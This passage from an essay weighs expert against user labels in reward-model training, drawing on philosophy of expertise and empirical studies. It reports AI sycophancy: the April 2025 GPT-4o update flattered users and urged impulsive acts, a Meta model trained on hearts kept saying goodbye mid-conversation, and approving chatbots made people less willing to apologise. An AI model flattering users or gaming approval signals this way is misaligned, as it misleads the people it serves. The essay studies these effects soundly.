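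### How many users outweigh one expert

If the developer keeps both labels, how much each should count depends on how often its source is right. Suppose exactly one of two answers, A and B, is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. An expert who is right 85% of the time picks A, and a user who is right 60% of the time picks B. If A is correct, the chance of these two votes is 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34. If B is correct, it is 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09. The odds in favour of A are therefore about 3.8 to 1.

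Each additional independent rater multiplies the odds by another factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a rater who is right with probability q gets the weight

w = log(q/(1 − q))

The expert's vote counts 1.73 and each user's counts 0.41. Four opposing users total 1.62, just short of the expert, so it takes five, who total 2.03, to outweigh the expert. If every vote counted equally, two users would be enough.

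A rater who is right half the time has a weight of zero. A user who is right 45% of the time has a weight of −0.20, so their vote for B is slight evidence for A. This could happen if users were drawn to confident answers and those answers were more often wrong. Developers should be slow to reverse anyone's votes on this basis, though, because 45% accuracy on 100 test questions is only one standard error below chance. The same accuracy on about 400 questions would be two standard errors below.

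The calculation depends heavily on users judging independently. Suppose they do so on half of all questions, but on the other half they all repeat the same popular belief, which is right 60% of the time. Each user is still right 60% of the time, but the combined result changes a great deal.

| Users who unanimously oppose the expert | Net weight for the expert's answer, if users are independent | Chance the expert is right, if users are independent | Chance the expert is right, if users often share a belief |
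|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 72% | 77% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 53% | 77% |
| 5 | −0.29 | 43% | 77% |

When users' judgments can come from a shared belief, five users who agree provide barely more evidence than one, because each additional user who agrees makes it more likely that they are all repeating that belief.

Shared errors weaken experts' votes too. Two independent experts would have a combined weight of 3.47, and nine independent users would be needed to outweigh them. If both experts learned the same outdated guideline and always make the same mistakes, they count as one expert, and five independent users can outweigh them. A developer who assumes that only the experts are independent therefore favours them from the start.

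Philosophers disagree about how far to discount shared opinions. Goldman argues that a novice should not simply count how many experts are on each side, because their opinions may not be independent. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument. People who repeat an opinion can still add some evidence if they are good at choosing whom to repeat.

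To use these weights in training, the developer could replace the share of votes for A with the probability that A is correct. With one expert against four independent users, the training target for the expert's answer would then be 53%, compared with 20% from a plain vote count. This only makes sense for questions with a right answer, because raters who are expressing a taste in prose have no accuracy to put into the formula.

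### Finding the experts

The 85% figure needs a basis, and finding one raises what Goldman calls the novice/expert problem of how a novice can justifiably choose between two apparent experts who disagree. Scientists can judge one another partly by comparing a colleague's claims with their own views, but novices have no views on the subject that they trust enough to use. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind.

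Picking the wrong authority is a serious problem for preemption, because it would replace good reasons with bad ones. Raz's account requires that people can form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

Lackey replies that a layperson may have evidence about an expert's reliability without having any about the subject. She adds that laypeople can assess an adviser by qualities such as clear explanation, careful listening and openness to other views. The first reply is stronger, because a clear and attentive adviser can still be wrong, just as a language model can write a clear, responsive answer with a dangerous omission. Users who cannot spot such errors in a chatbot's answers will probably struggle to spot them in an adviser's.

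Goldman's comparison with eyewitnesses is more useful to developers. A juror who didn't see the crime can still find out whether a witness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is. Similarly, a developer who knows no pharmacology can test applicants on questions with established answers. If an applicant scores 85% on a 100-question test, the margin of error is about seven points either way. It would take four to seven independent users to outweigh that applicant, depending on where in that range the applicant's true accuracy lies.

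A test of this kind measures raters' accuracy only on settled questions. They may do worse on unsettled questions, where their help would be most valuable. Someone also still has to know enough to write the answer key.

### Experts who differ and change their minds

Another objection is that there may be no stable expert judgment to follow. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. Three researched language technology and six worked in the IT industry. They scored each proposal on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness.

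Without examples to learn from, the model matched the expert's score exactly 2% to 34% of the time, depending on the expert. Further training on a small set of each expert's scores raised this to between 22% and 46%. Lin and colleagues also tried a lighter method that makes small, targeted changes to the model. With this method, adding the criteria that the experts said they used lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 points. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words. They also wrote down their criteria after scoring, so some of what they wrote may be rationalisation.

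When the experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores they compared, but since all the reported shares are multiples of one eighth, the number could be as low as eight.

These results are evidence against following experts on matters like innovativeness, where there may be no right answer, but they are weaker evidence against following them on drug interactions. The researchers tested one small model and counted only exact matches in their main results, so a near miss counted the same as a large error. A preference label may also be more stable than a score, since an expert who has become more generous might raise both proposals' scores by a point and still prefer the same one.

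Good judges can also be somewhat inconsistent. An expert who is right 85% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will give the same answer twice to a yes-or-no question only 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Two independent experts of that accuracy would agree with each other equally often. If they agree much less, they are less accurate than the developer assumed, or the question has no single right answer.

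The finding about written criteria is harder to dismiss. A developer who can't afford many expert labels may ask experts to write rules and have a language model apply them. If experts can't fully describe how they judge, the model may follow every rule and still choose answers they would reject. The developer can test for this by having the experts label a sample of comparisons without looking at the rules, then comparing their choices with the model's.

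## The case for following users

An expert who is right about every fact can still choose the wrong answer for the person who asked. In a hypothetical case, a woman with advanced cancer asks a chatbot to compare two drugs. Patients on the stronger drug live 24 months but are nauseous for most of that time, while those on the milder one live 18 months and feel fairly well. Her oncologist knows these figures, but the better answer for her also depends on how much she minds nausea, what she wants to do with her time and how much medical detail she can understand.

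Defenders of user preference often run two arguments together here. The argument from knowledge treats the user as the better-informed judge:

1. Which answer is best for a user depends partly on that user's aims, circumstances and level of understanding.
2. The user knows these better than an expert does.
3. In the comparison at hand, this knowledge matters more than the expert's knowledge of the subject.
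4. So the label should follow the user.

The argument from standing treats the user as the person entitled to decide:

1. Some decisions belong to the person whose life they mainly affect.
2. That person may make them even when someone else would decide better.
3. Choosing between the two answers is such a decision, or part of one.
4. So the label should follow the user.

Evidence that users make mistakes can refute only the argument from knowledge. Suppose a parent prefers the fever advice that leaves out the warning about babies under three months. The parent wants a healthy baby, so the choice works against the parent's own aim, and premise 3 is false for that comparison. The argument from standing doesn't depend on people deciding well, so a list of bad decisions can't refute it. A critic has to show that the decision isn't the user's own, that the user can't make it, or that picking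 an answer isn't deciding anything. The parent's standing is limited for the first reason, because the advice is meant to benefit the baby.

### Skill in medicine and skill in valuing outcomes

The bioethicist Robert Veatch thought it was a mistake to assume that someone with technical skill in a field is also skilled at the value judgments that arise in it. He called this mistake the *generalization of expertise* in a 1973 article. An example would be assuming that an oncologist is a better judge than the patient of whether six more months of life are worth the nausea.

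An oncologist's technical skill isn't enough to determine which drug is better for a patient. Suppose a stronger drug gives her 24 months with nausea and a weaker one gives her 18 months without it. If a month with nausea is worth a fraction v of a month without it to her, the stronger drug is better when 24v is more than 18, so v must be above 0.75. Clinical trials provide the numbers of months but not her v, so an oncologist who concludes that she should take the stronger drug is assuming that her v is above 0.75.

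Veatch's point is that medical skill doesn't imply skill at valuing outcomes. It doesn't show that patients are good at valuing them, and doctors may have relevant knowledge. An oncologist who has treated 200 people with the stronger drug knows how many came to regret it, and can ask a new patient what she hopes for. But people who choose a career in prolonging life may value survival more than their patients do.

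### Judges who asked the question and judges who didn't

Search engine researchers have tested how much the asker's own knowledge matters. To compare search engines, they collect search requests and documents, and judges mark which documents are relevant to each request. *Mix and Match* (2018) explains that NIST, the US standards institute, typically has the same person write a request and judge the results, because that person knows best what they are looking for. Any other judge has less information, since a written request is never complete.

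Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three classes of judge, which they called gold, silver and bronze.

| | Expert in the search task | Not an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the question | Gold | (none) |
| Did not write the question | Silver | Bronze |

The three groups of judges agreed little about which documents were relevant. Switching groups also made small but consistent changes to the search systems' scores and rankings. Bailey and colleagues prefer gold judges and conclude that bronze judges may not be able to replace the other two groups.

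The differences between gold and silver judges suggest that having asked the question adds something to expertise. But the experiment had no judges who wrote the question and weren't experts, as most chatbot users do and are, so it doesn't show whether a patient's label is better than a pharmacist's. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, note that gold judges agreed more with silver judges than with bronze ones, so expertise seems to matter too. They also point out that Bailey and colleagues did not directly compare the judges' accuracy. Preferring gold judges therefore assumes that the asker is right.

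Chouldechova and Mease tested whether people judge search results more accurately when the searches are their own. They collected 23,530 searches from paid assessors' own Google histories. They then showed assessors two sets of ten results side by side, having made one set worse on purpose, for example by moving Google's 11th and 12th results into second and third place. Assessors picked the set they would prefer if they had made the search. Each assessor judged their own searches and five randomly chosen ones, so the same people served as askers and as outsiders. In all five experiments of this kind, askers preferred the better set more strongly than outsiders did.

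"Better" here means closer to Google's own ranking, a reasonable standard but not an independent one. A sixth experiment avoided this problem by testing a real change to Google's algorithm. Outsiders disliked the change, while askers were roughly neutral, which was closer to what Google had seen in live traffic. Chouldechova and Mease could not publish the details, which they admit makes the result less convincing.

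The gap between the asker's judgments and an outsider's can be modest when the asker explains the request well. For *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016) asked 20 people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, to describe things they wanted to find out. The participants then judged web pages for their own searches and for other people's. Outsiders knew far less about the topics (2.1 against 5.3 on a seven-point scale), but they agreed with the asker on 79% of judgments, when about half would have matched by chance. Agreement was 84% for questions with a single answer, such as the year the original Vienna State Opera House was completed, and 75% for open questions, such as what led to the recession of 2008.

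Those askers had written an average of 86 words about what they wanted, why, and what would count as relevant. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new judges regrade an existing collection whose queries averaged about eight words and had no further description. Overlap between judges was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 in Sheffield. The studies also used different documents and grading scales, so the longer descriptions probably don't explain the whole difference.

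The organisers of a search evaluation that followed Bailey's experiment also tried giving judges more context. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track*, outside judges received the final response to each enquiry as well as the enquirer's email. But some of what askers know is harder to pass on. The Sheffield participants sometimes considered whether a page told them anything new, which an outsider couldn't judge.

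These results support the premise that users know things about their own requests that others don't. They also weaken the inference that reward models should therefore follow the user's label, because a developer could instead give expert raters a fuller description of the user. For example, a patient can tell the oncologist much of what he was missing by writing that she would rather feel well than live as long as possible.

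### Being right and being in charge

A patient who tells her oncologist what she wants does not give him the right to decide for her. David Estlund, the philosopher whose comparison with juries Coyne borrows, argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being correct does not make someone the boss. He calls the mistake of assuming otherwise the expert/boss fallacy. He was arguing against the idea that the wisest citizens should rule, but the point also holds in private life. An accountant may manage money better than her brother, but that doesn't give her the right to spend his salary.

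Someone who thinks a patient has the standing to decide her own treatment can still accept all of Raz's account of authority. His normal justification thesis seems to favor experts, since it bases authority on helping people act on the reasons they already have. But Raz also requires that deciding correctly matter more than deciding for oneself, and the patient's defender can argue that her treatment does not meet this condition.

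The patient's case shows that one of the two arguments can weaken while the other still holds. Suppose she puts v at 0.6. The stronger drug then gives her the equivalent of 14.4 good months, and she prefers the milder drug's 18. Now suppose that patients who dreaded the nausea as much as she does are surveyed after three months on the stronger drug, and they rate v at 0.85. At 0.85, the stronger drug would give her the equivalent of 20.4 good months. The survey is evidence that she has misjudged her future experience, so it weakens the argument from knowledge, and the oncologist should tell her about it. But it gives him no right to put her on the stronger drug, and she may still refuse it after reading the survey.

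How much this settles about preference labels depends on how the two answers differ.

| How the two answers differ | Argument from knowledge | Argument from standing |
|---|---|---|
| One gives a false survival figure | Supports the expert, who knows the figure | Gives the user no claim, since the figure isn't hers to decide |
| One uses terms she can't follow | Supports the user | Supports the user, since she needs to understand the answer to decide |
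| One starts with survival, the other with daily life | Supports the user, who knows what worries her | Supports the user |
| They recommend different drugs | Depends on how well she predicts her own experience | Makes the choice of drug hers, but not necessarily the chatbot's opinion |

The last row shows why premise 3 is the weakest in the argument from standing. The patient is entitled to choose the milder drug, but that doesn't entitle her to have an adviser recommend it. An oncologist can respect her decision while telling her that he would choose differently. Her standing requires the answer to leave the choice to her and give her what she needs to make it, which is less than premise 3 claims. A quick rating also may not express a real choice.

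### When other users outvote the asker

Both arguments concern one woman and her own question, while a reward model learns from many people and applies what it learns to others. Suppose 100 patients with her illness compare an answer that puts survival first with one that puts comfort first, and 70 choose survival. If nothing in their questions distinguishes the patients, the reward model will score the survival answer higher, and training can lead the language model to give it almost every time. The 30 patients who chose comfort would then usually get the answer that the other patients preferred.

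The 30 in the minority are not deciding for themselves. A person's right to choose their own treatment doesn't include a right to choose someone else's, even when 70 people agree. The minority may even be worse off than if the oncologist had chosen, since he at least knows the survival figures.

Democracies often overrule minorities, but mostly where people have to share an outcome, such as the route of a road. Patients don't have to share an answer, because a chatbot can write a different one for each of them. A developer who can build only one score does face a shared choice, and a vote might be a fair way to make it. But the vote would then have the authority of a representative body, which on Coyne's account requires a representative sample. The people who happen to click a rating button are unlikely to be a representative sample.

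Pooling users' labels weakens the argument from knowledge less than the argument from the right to decide. The model loses what each patient knows only about herself, but it can still learn what patients have in common. If most of them can't follow an answer full of trial jargon, their combined labels will show it, while an oncologist who reads jargon every day might not notice. Pooled labels are therefore good evidence about the typical user, but an individual's right to decide is not a reason to follow them.

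### Scores that depend on who is asking

A reward model can take information about the user as an input, so that the comfort-first answer scores higher for this patient and the survival-first answer scores higher for another. The simplest way to supply that information is for the patient to include her priorities in her question. This answers the pooling objection in principle, provided that reward models respond to what users tell them.

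Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether 24 reward-model configurations could pick the answer that best suited a request. They had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 requests, varying in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then wrote a version of the request that the answer suited best. For a question about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition went with a terse, formal answer, while a request for help explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop went with a casual, wordy one. A reward model passed if it scored the matching answer above the others.

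The best model picked the matching answer over a mismatched one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A different model was best at ranking the matching answer above all three others, which it did 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The two models scored within 0.2 points of each other on both measures but differed much more in consistency. When Zhou and Li reworded the requests without changing their meaning, the first model kept the same ranking of the four answers across three wordings in 58% of cases, and the second in only 16%.

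A score conditioned on the user that was right 70% of the time for everyone would satisfy 70% of each group, while a pooled score would satisfy all of the majority and none of the minority. If the patients were split 70–30, both scores would satisfy 70% of them overall. With a 55–45 split, the conditioned score would satisfy more people, and with a 90–10 split, the pooled score would. A developer who cares only about the total might therefore keep the pooled score for lopsided questions, but one who accepts the argument from standing has a reason not to.

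The 70% is only a rough guide to how a medical chatbot would do. Language models wrote RMGAP's requests and answers, so accuracy on it measures agreement with the benchmark's design rather than with real users. The answers also differ only in style. A model that can tell a formal request from a casual one may not recognise that "I want to be well enough for my daughter's wedding" is a reason to put comfort first. Zhou and Li did not test whether training with reward models that do well on RMGAP produces better language models.

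RMGAP's requests also make the preference fairly clear, while real users often leave theirs out. A developer could guess the missing preferences from a user's age or past conversations. But a guess based on what similar people chose still pools preferences, just over a smaller group. The guess may be accurate, which would satisfy the argument from knowledge, but the user still hasn't decided anything. Asking her comes closer to respecting her standing, though she has to answer an extra question.

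Following users also requires choosing which of their views the score should follow. For *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to everyday dilemmas. The first adviser recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured, but for reasons based on a competing value. The second argued from the participant's values to the opposite decision, for example by telling someone who puts family first to take a promotion because the money would help the children. The third matched the participant's values in both its decision and its reasons. When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants picked the second adviser, which matched only their reasons, 40% of the time, more often than either of the others.

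A score that rewards agreement with the user's conclusions would therefore miss something many people want from advice, and it would encourage sycophancy. However, Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire rather than using the participants' own decisions, so some participants may have agreed with the adviser that was supposed to oppose them.

Participants then considered using the same advisers for new, hypothetical tasks. They chose no adviser 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf, even though one of the three matched both their values and the decision those values favoured. Some may have doubted that the advisers were competent. Others may have wanted to make the decision themselves, which a more accurate score would not let them do.

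## What it means to say that a user prefers an answer

A developer who decides to follow users still has to choose when to ask them, because people may judge an answer differently when they first read it, after they have thought about it and after they have acted on it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put £10,000 of his savings into a friend's new café. The chatbot could congratulate him and explain how to draw up an agreement (answer A), or it could tell him to look at the café's accounts first and warn him that he could lose the money (answer B).

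| Sense of "prefers" | When he judges | What he knows by then | Which answer he favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate preference | On reading the two answers | Only what they say | A |
| Considered preference | After seeing the accounts and thinking overnight | The café loses money every month | B |
| Later satisfaction | Two years after following A | The café did well after all | A |

Immediate preference is what the user likes while reading, and a click records it. Considered preference is the answer the user would favour after learning the relevant facts and thinking about them. Later satisfaction is how content the user is with the answer they followed once they know the result.

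Later satisfaction draws on experience, but it partly measures luck. If 30% of cafés in this position succeed, about 30 of every 100 men who follow A will be glad they did, although all 100 took the same gamble. A developer can average out the luck by surveying many users, but each user acts on only one answer, so nobody can compare both answers from experience. Considered preference is what the man would favour if he saw the accounts, which remains a guess until someone shows them to him. Immediate preferences are the easiest to train on because only they reach the developer in large numbers at almost no cost.

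### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, and the small number who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this round of hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it.

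OpenAI sided with the users and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had convinced it that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call" and has promised to block future launches over warnings like the testers', even when A/B tests look good. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was acting on the A/B results despite those warnings.

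This case supports a narrower conclusion than that experts were right and users were wrong. The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. In Coyne's terms, they were extending the company's judgment, and nothing in the account suggests that they knew more than users about medicine or relationships. They also sensed a problem without identifying it.

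The update also drew a public backlash for being "overly sycophantic", according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Users' ratings before release therefore conflicted with other users' reactions after it, as well as with the testers' unease. People may have enjoyed the flattery at first and then tired of it, or the complaints may have come from people who would have disliked it from the start. OpenAI's account doesn't settle which, because it gives no figures and doesn't follow individual users over time.

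It also leaves open how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift. The company still considers the buttons useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Training a model to earn hearts

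In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta better isolated the effect of user reactions by changing how much the reactions counted in training while leaving the other reward weights unchanged. They used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot attach to about one reply in 1,000.

Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart, and trained a reward model to predict which replies had one. They then trained three versions of a language model with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered about a million messages.

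| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The smaller rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. Training on hearts therefore rewarded farewells, and the version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes kept saying goodbye while users continued the conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

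A heart shows that the user was pleased, but the developer still has to work out what pleased them. Someone who leaves one on a farewell may be thanking the chatbot for the previous ten replies. The absence of a heart is even harder to interpret. Han and colleagues treated every reply without one as a negative example, though most of those users had probably just read the reply and moved on. The resulting reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the language model for correctly refusing requests.

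Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with what users do later. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This doesn't show that earning more hearts brings people back, since people who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and return. Users may also come back dissatisfied, as the man with the café might if he needed to ask how to recover his money.

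The helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained on the choices of annotators. Han and colleagues call these annotators experts, apparently because they followed detailed guidelines, not because they knew the subjects. The 16% drop in the scores shows that optimizing for hearts moved the language model away from what the annotators valued, but it doesn't measure how much less useful the answers were to the people who asked.

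### Advice that people like and what it does to them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, on how sycophantic advice affects the people who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a quarrel whom Reddit commenters had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the commenters. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of the chatbots had instructions to approve of what the user had done, and the rest had instructions to disapprove.

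In the third experiment, people who talked to the approving chatbot rated the quality of its replies 9% higher and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. On a seven-point scale, they also felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The two experiments with imagined quarrels showed the same pattern, with larger effects on people's sense of being right. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system rather than a person lowered their rating of it but did not protect them from its influence.

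People immediately preferred the sycophantic chatbot, but it is less clear which one they would have favoured on reflection, and they might have wanted neither. The imagined quarrels came with an outside verdict that the person had behaved badly, but the third experiment had no such verdict. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. It may have talked some blameless people into apologising.

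Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, explaining that readers often took neutral replies as approval. This means a developer can't remove sycophancy just by telling a model not to take sides.

Participants' descriptions of the approving chatbot are better evidence that their ratings weren't considered judgments. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the preprint's data they used such words about as often for the approving chatbot as for the disapproving one. A person who wants an outside view, but hears their own view repeated and calls it objective, has misjudged what they received. Cheng and colleagues suggest in the preprint that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, but leave testing this to future work.

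In schoolwork, researchers can measure the later effect of help without relying on how anyone felt about it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high-school mathematics students two tutors built on GPT-4. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, so students could ask it for the answer, and the other had instructions designed to protect learning. The study included nearly a thousand students, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Students did 48% better with the ordinary tutor than without one, and 127% better with the safeguarded tutor. When the researchers took the ordinary tutor away, the students who had used it did 17% worse than students who had never had access.

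A developer would rank the ordinary tutor above no tutor if they scored it by students' results while using it, but below no tutor if they scored it by students' results afterwards. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper released in June 2026 that has not yet been peer reviewed, adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the work that leads to learning, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*.

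It isn't necessarily a mistake for a student to want the direct answer. A student who hopes to pass the exam has reason, on reflection, to prefer a hint, but one who only needs to finish tonight's homework may not. The figures show a loss of marks that a thoughtful student would consider, but they don't measure how much any particular student would care about it.

### A choice before and after an explanation

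A researcher could measure a considered preference by giving people the missing facts and seeing what they choose. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, came close to doing this in Bangalore. Doctors in India often prescribe antibiotics and give injections for illnesses that don't need them, so patients may expect treatment that differs from what clinical guidelines recommend.

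The researchers wrote conversations in which a patient described a cold, a toddler's viral diarrhoea or a tension headache. Two chatbots reached the same diagnosis but recommended different treatments. For the cold, one followed the guidelines and suggested rest, fluids, steam inhalation and paracetamol if the fever rose. The other suggested rest, fluids and the customary five-day course of antibiotics. In July 2024, the researchers showed the conversations to 100 adults at a large institution, from kitchen staff to engineers, and asked which chatbot's advice they would accept.

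Of these 100 people, 54% preferred the customary chatbot, meaning they chose it for at least two of the three illnesses. That is not significantly more than half, since a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. But 64% of people with a university degree preferred the guideline chatbot, compared with 28% of those whose education had ended by grade 12.

Some participants did not regard rest as treatment. One asked why he would take time off work to see a doctor who told him to go home. Others preferred the chatbot that sounded more like their own doctor, and one found the guideline chatbot less believable because it offered options. Only two people said they preferred the guideline advice because antibiotics are unsuitable for viral infections.

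For a second group of 100, the researchers added a sentence of explanation to the guideline chatbot's advice and left the customary chatbot's advice unchanged. For the cold, for example, the guideline chatbot now added that antibiotics treat bacterial infections "as opposed to the common cold". In this group, 85% preferred the guideline chatbot. People with less education were still more likely than graduates to choose the customary one, but preferences shifted at both education levels.

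The rise from 46% to 85% is too large to be due to chance, since its standard error is only about six points. However, the researchers approached two separate samples of people on campus and did not assign them to the groups at random. The groups were similar in age, sex and education but may have differed in other ways. No participant compared the explained and unexplained versions directly, so the results don't show how many individuals would have changed their minds.

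The 85% figure may also not measure considered preference because only the guideline chatbot gave a reason for its choice of treatment. One participant liked the explanations because they "can be cross-checked". Another said that giving a rationale showed the chatbot was educated, but a confident false explanation might have given the same impression. A fairer test would have the customary chatbot give a reason too, perhaps that many patients recover within five days of starting antibiotics. That is true of colds, but only because most people would have recovered anyway. If participants still preferred the guideline advice by a wide margin, we could be more confident that they were responding to the facts.

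Even so, the study shows how much the apparent conflict between experts and users can depend on when someone asks. A developer who collected labels from the first group would have concluded that many users want antibiotics that doctors don't want to prescribe. Labels from the second group would have shown little of that conflict.

### Whose considered preference is it?

A developer who can say that users' clicks don't express what they really prefer risks attributing his own preferences to them. The economist Robert Sugden has long criticised a similar practice in his field. In *Taking Unconsidered Preferences Seriously* (2017), which he first drafted in 2005, he argues that in many settings people don't have preferences that are both coherent and considered.

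Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) develop the objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. "Preference purification" is their term for trying to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without error. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Already owning the mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, so the two figures seem inconsistent. But the experiment doesn't show whether the first is too high or the second too low.

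Purification assumes that better reasoning would reveal what a person prefers. Infante and colleagues test this assumption with an imaginary man called Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is prominently displayed. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory. These abilities don't guarantee that the cake's position would stop affecting him. If it still does, Joe has no hidden preference about cake that is independent of its position, and a theorist who claims to have found one has supplied it himself.

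Similarly, a chatbot developer who dislikes exclamation marks might decide that users would, on reflection, prefer a sober tone. OpenAI writes that it is responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. That is hard to dispute after the GPT-4o episode, but it also lets the company discount any feedback it dislikes.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes. When several companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, customers who overpay have presumably not chosen to. The theorist can identify the mistake because everyone wants the lower price and the prices can be ranked without asking anyone. Choosing antibiotics for a cold is similar, provided the patient wants to recover and the antibiotics won't help. The man with the café is a mixed case. He can learn something from the accounts about his chances of getting the money back, but he can't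 learn from any accounts how much he should value helping a friend.

One reply to Sugden is to inform users and ask them again, so that they reach the verdict themselves. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden recalls that Kahneman and Tversky relied on a similar idea in their paper on decisions under risk, arguing that people would normally correct their deviations from the standard theory when they could. Asking users is better than assuming they would make the correction, because they may decline to correct what the theorist calls an error.

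Sugden answers that the informed choice can depend on how someone presents the information. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sugden's exchange with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about Thomas, a patient deciding whether to have an operation. Thomas's choice depends on whether he focuses on the benefits or the risks. Both presentations may be accurate, so the doctor can't use accuracy to choose between them. In Bangalore, too, the researchers and their physician advisers decided what to put in the extra sentence.

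Sunstein defends the aim of making people better off as they themselves judge it. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017), he separates people who already have clear preferences, people who struggle with self-control, and harder cases like Thomas's, in which the presentation can shape the preference. For the hard cases, Sunstein suggests inquiring directly into people's welfare or finding out what "informed, active choosers" typically select. The choices of other informed patients would be useful evidence for Thomas, but they can't reveal his own preference, and relying on them would again let a majority decide for him. Inquiring into welfare again requires deciding whose standard to use. Asking people how satisfied they are doesn't avoid the difficulty either because, as Infante and colleagues point out, such judgments also change with what people are thinking about.

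A developer can at least measure how much the presentation matters. Suppose he shows all users the same facts, but a random half see the risks first and the other half see the benefits first. If 85% of the first group and 60% of the second choose answer B, the order changes the choice of at least 25% of users. But B still has a clear lead, because users who would choose B in either order outnumber those who would choose A in either order by 45 percentage points (85 + 60 − 100), however many users would switch.

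If the figures were 70% and 30%, that lead would be zero, and whoever chose the order would decide which answer won. Infante and colleagues describe a similar proposal by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, who would respect a person's choices when irrelevant conditions don't change them and accept that the remaining cases are ambiguous. A developer could leave an ambiguous pair out of the training data, or train the chatbot to ask the user what matters most before it answers.

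The test detects the effects of order, but both versions contain only the facts the developer thought relevant. One participant in Bangalore kept to the medicine because the patient faced pressure at work, which the explanation about antibiotics didn't address. Users need a chance to ask for omitted facts before they choose again.

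## When following experts is paternalistic

A developer who decides which facts users see has some control over what they choose. If he leaves out a fact because he thinks users will choose better without it, they can fairly accuse him of paternalism, even if a panel of doctors advised him to. The same accusation could also be made against following experts in general, and its strength depends on what paternalism is and what the experts get to decide.

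### What counts as paternalism

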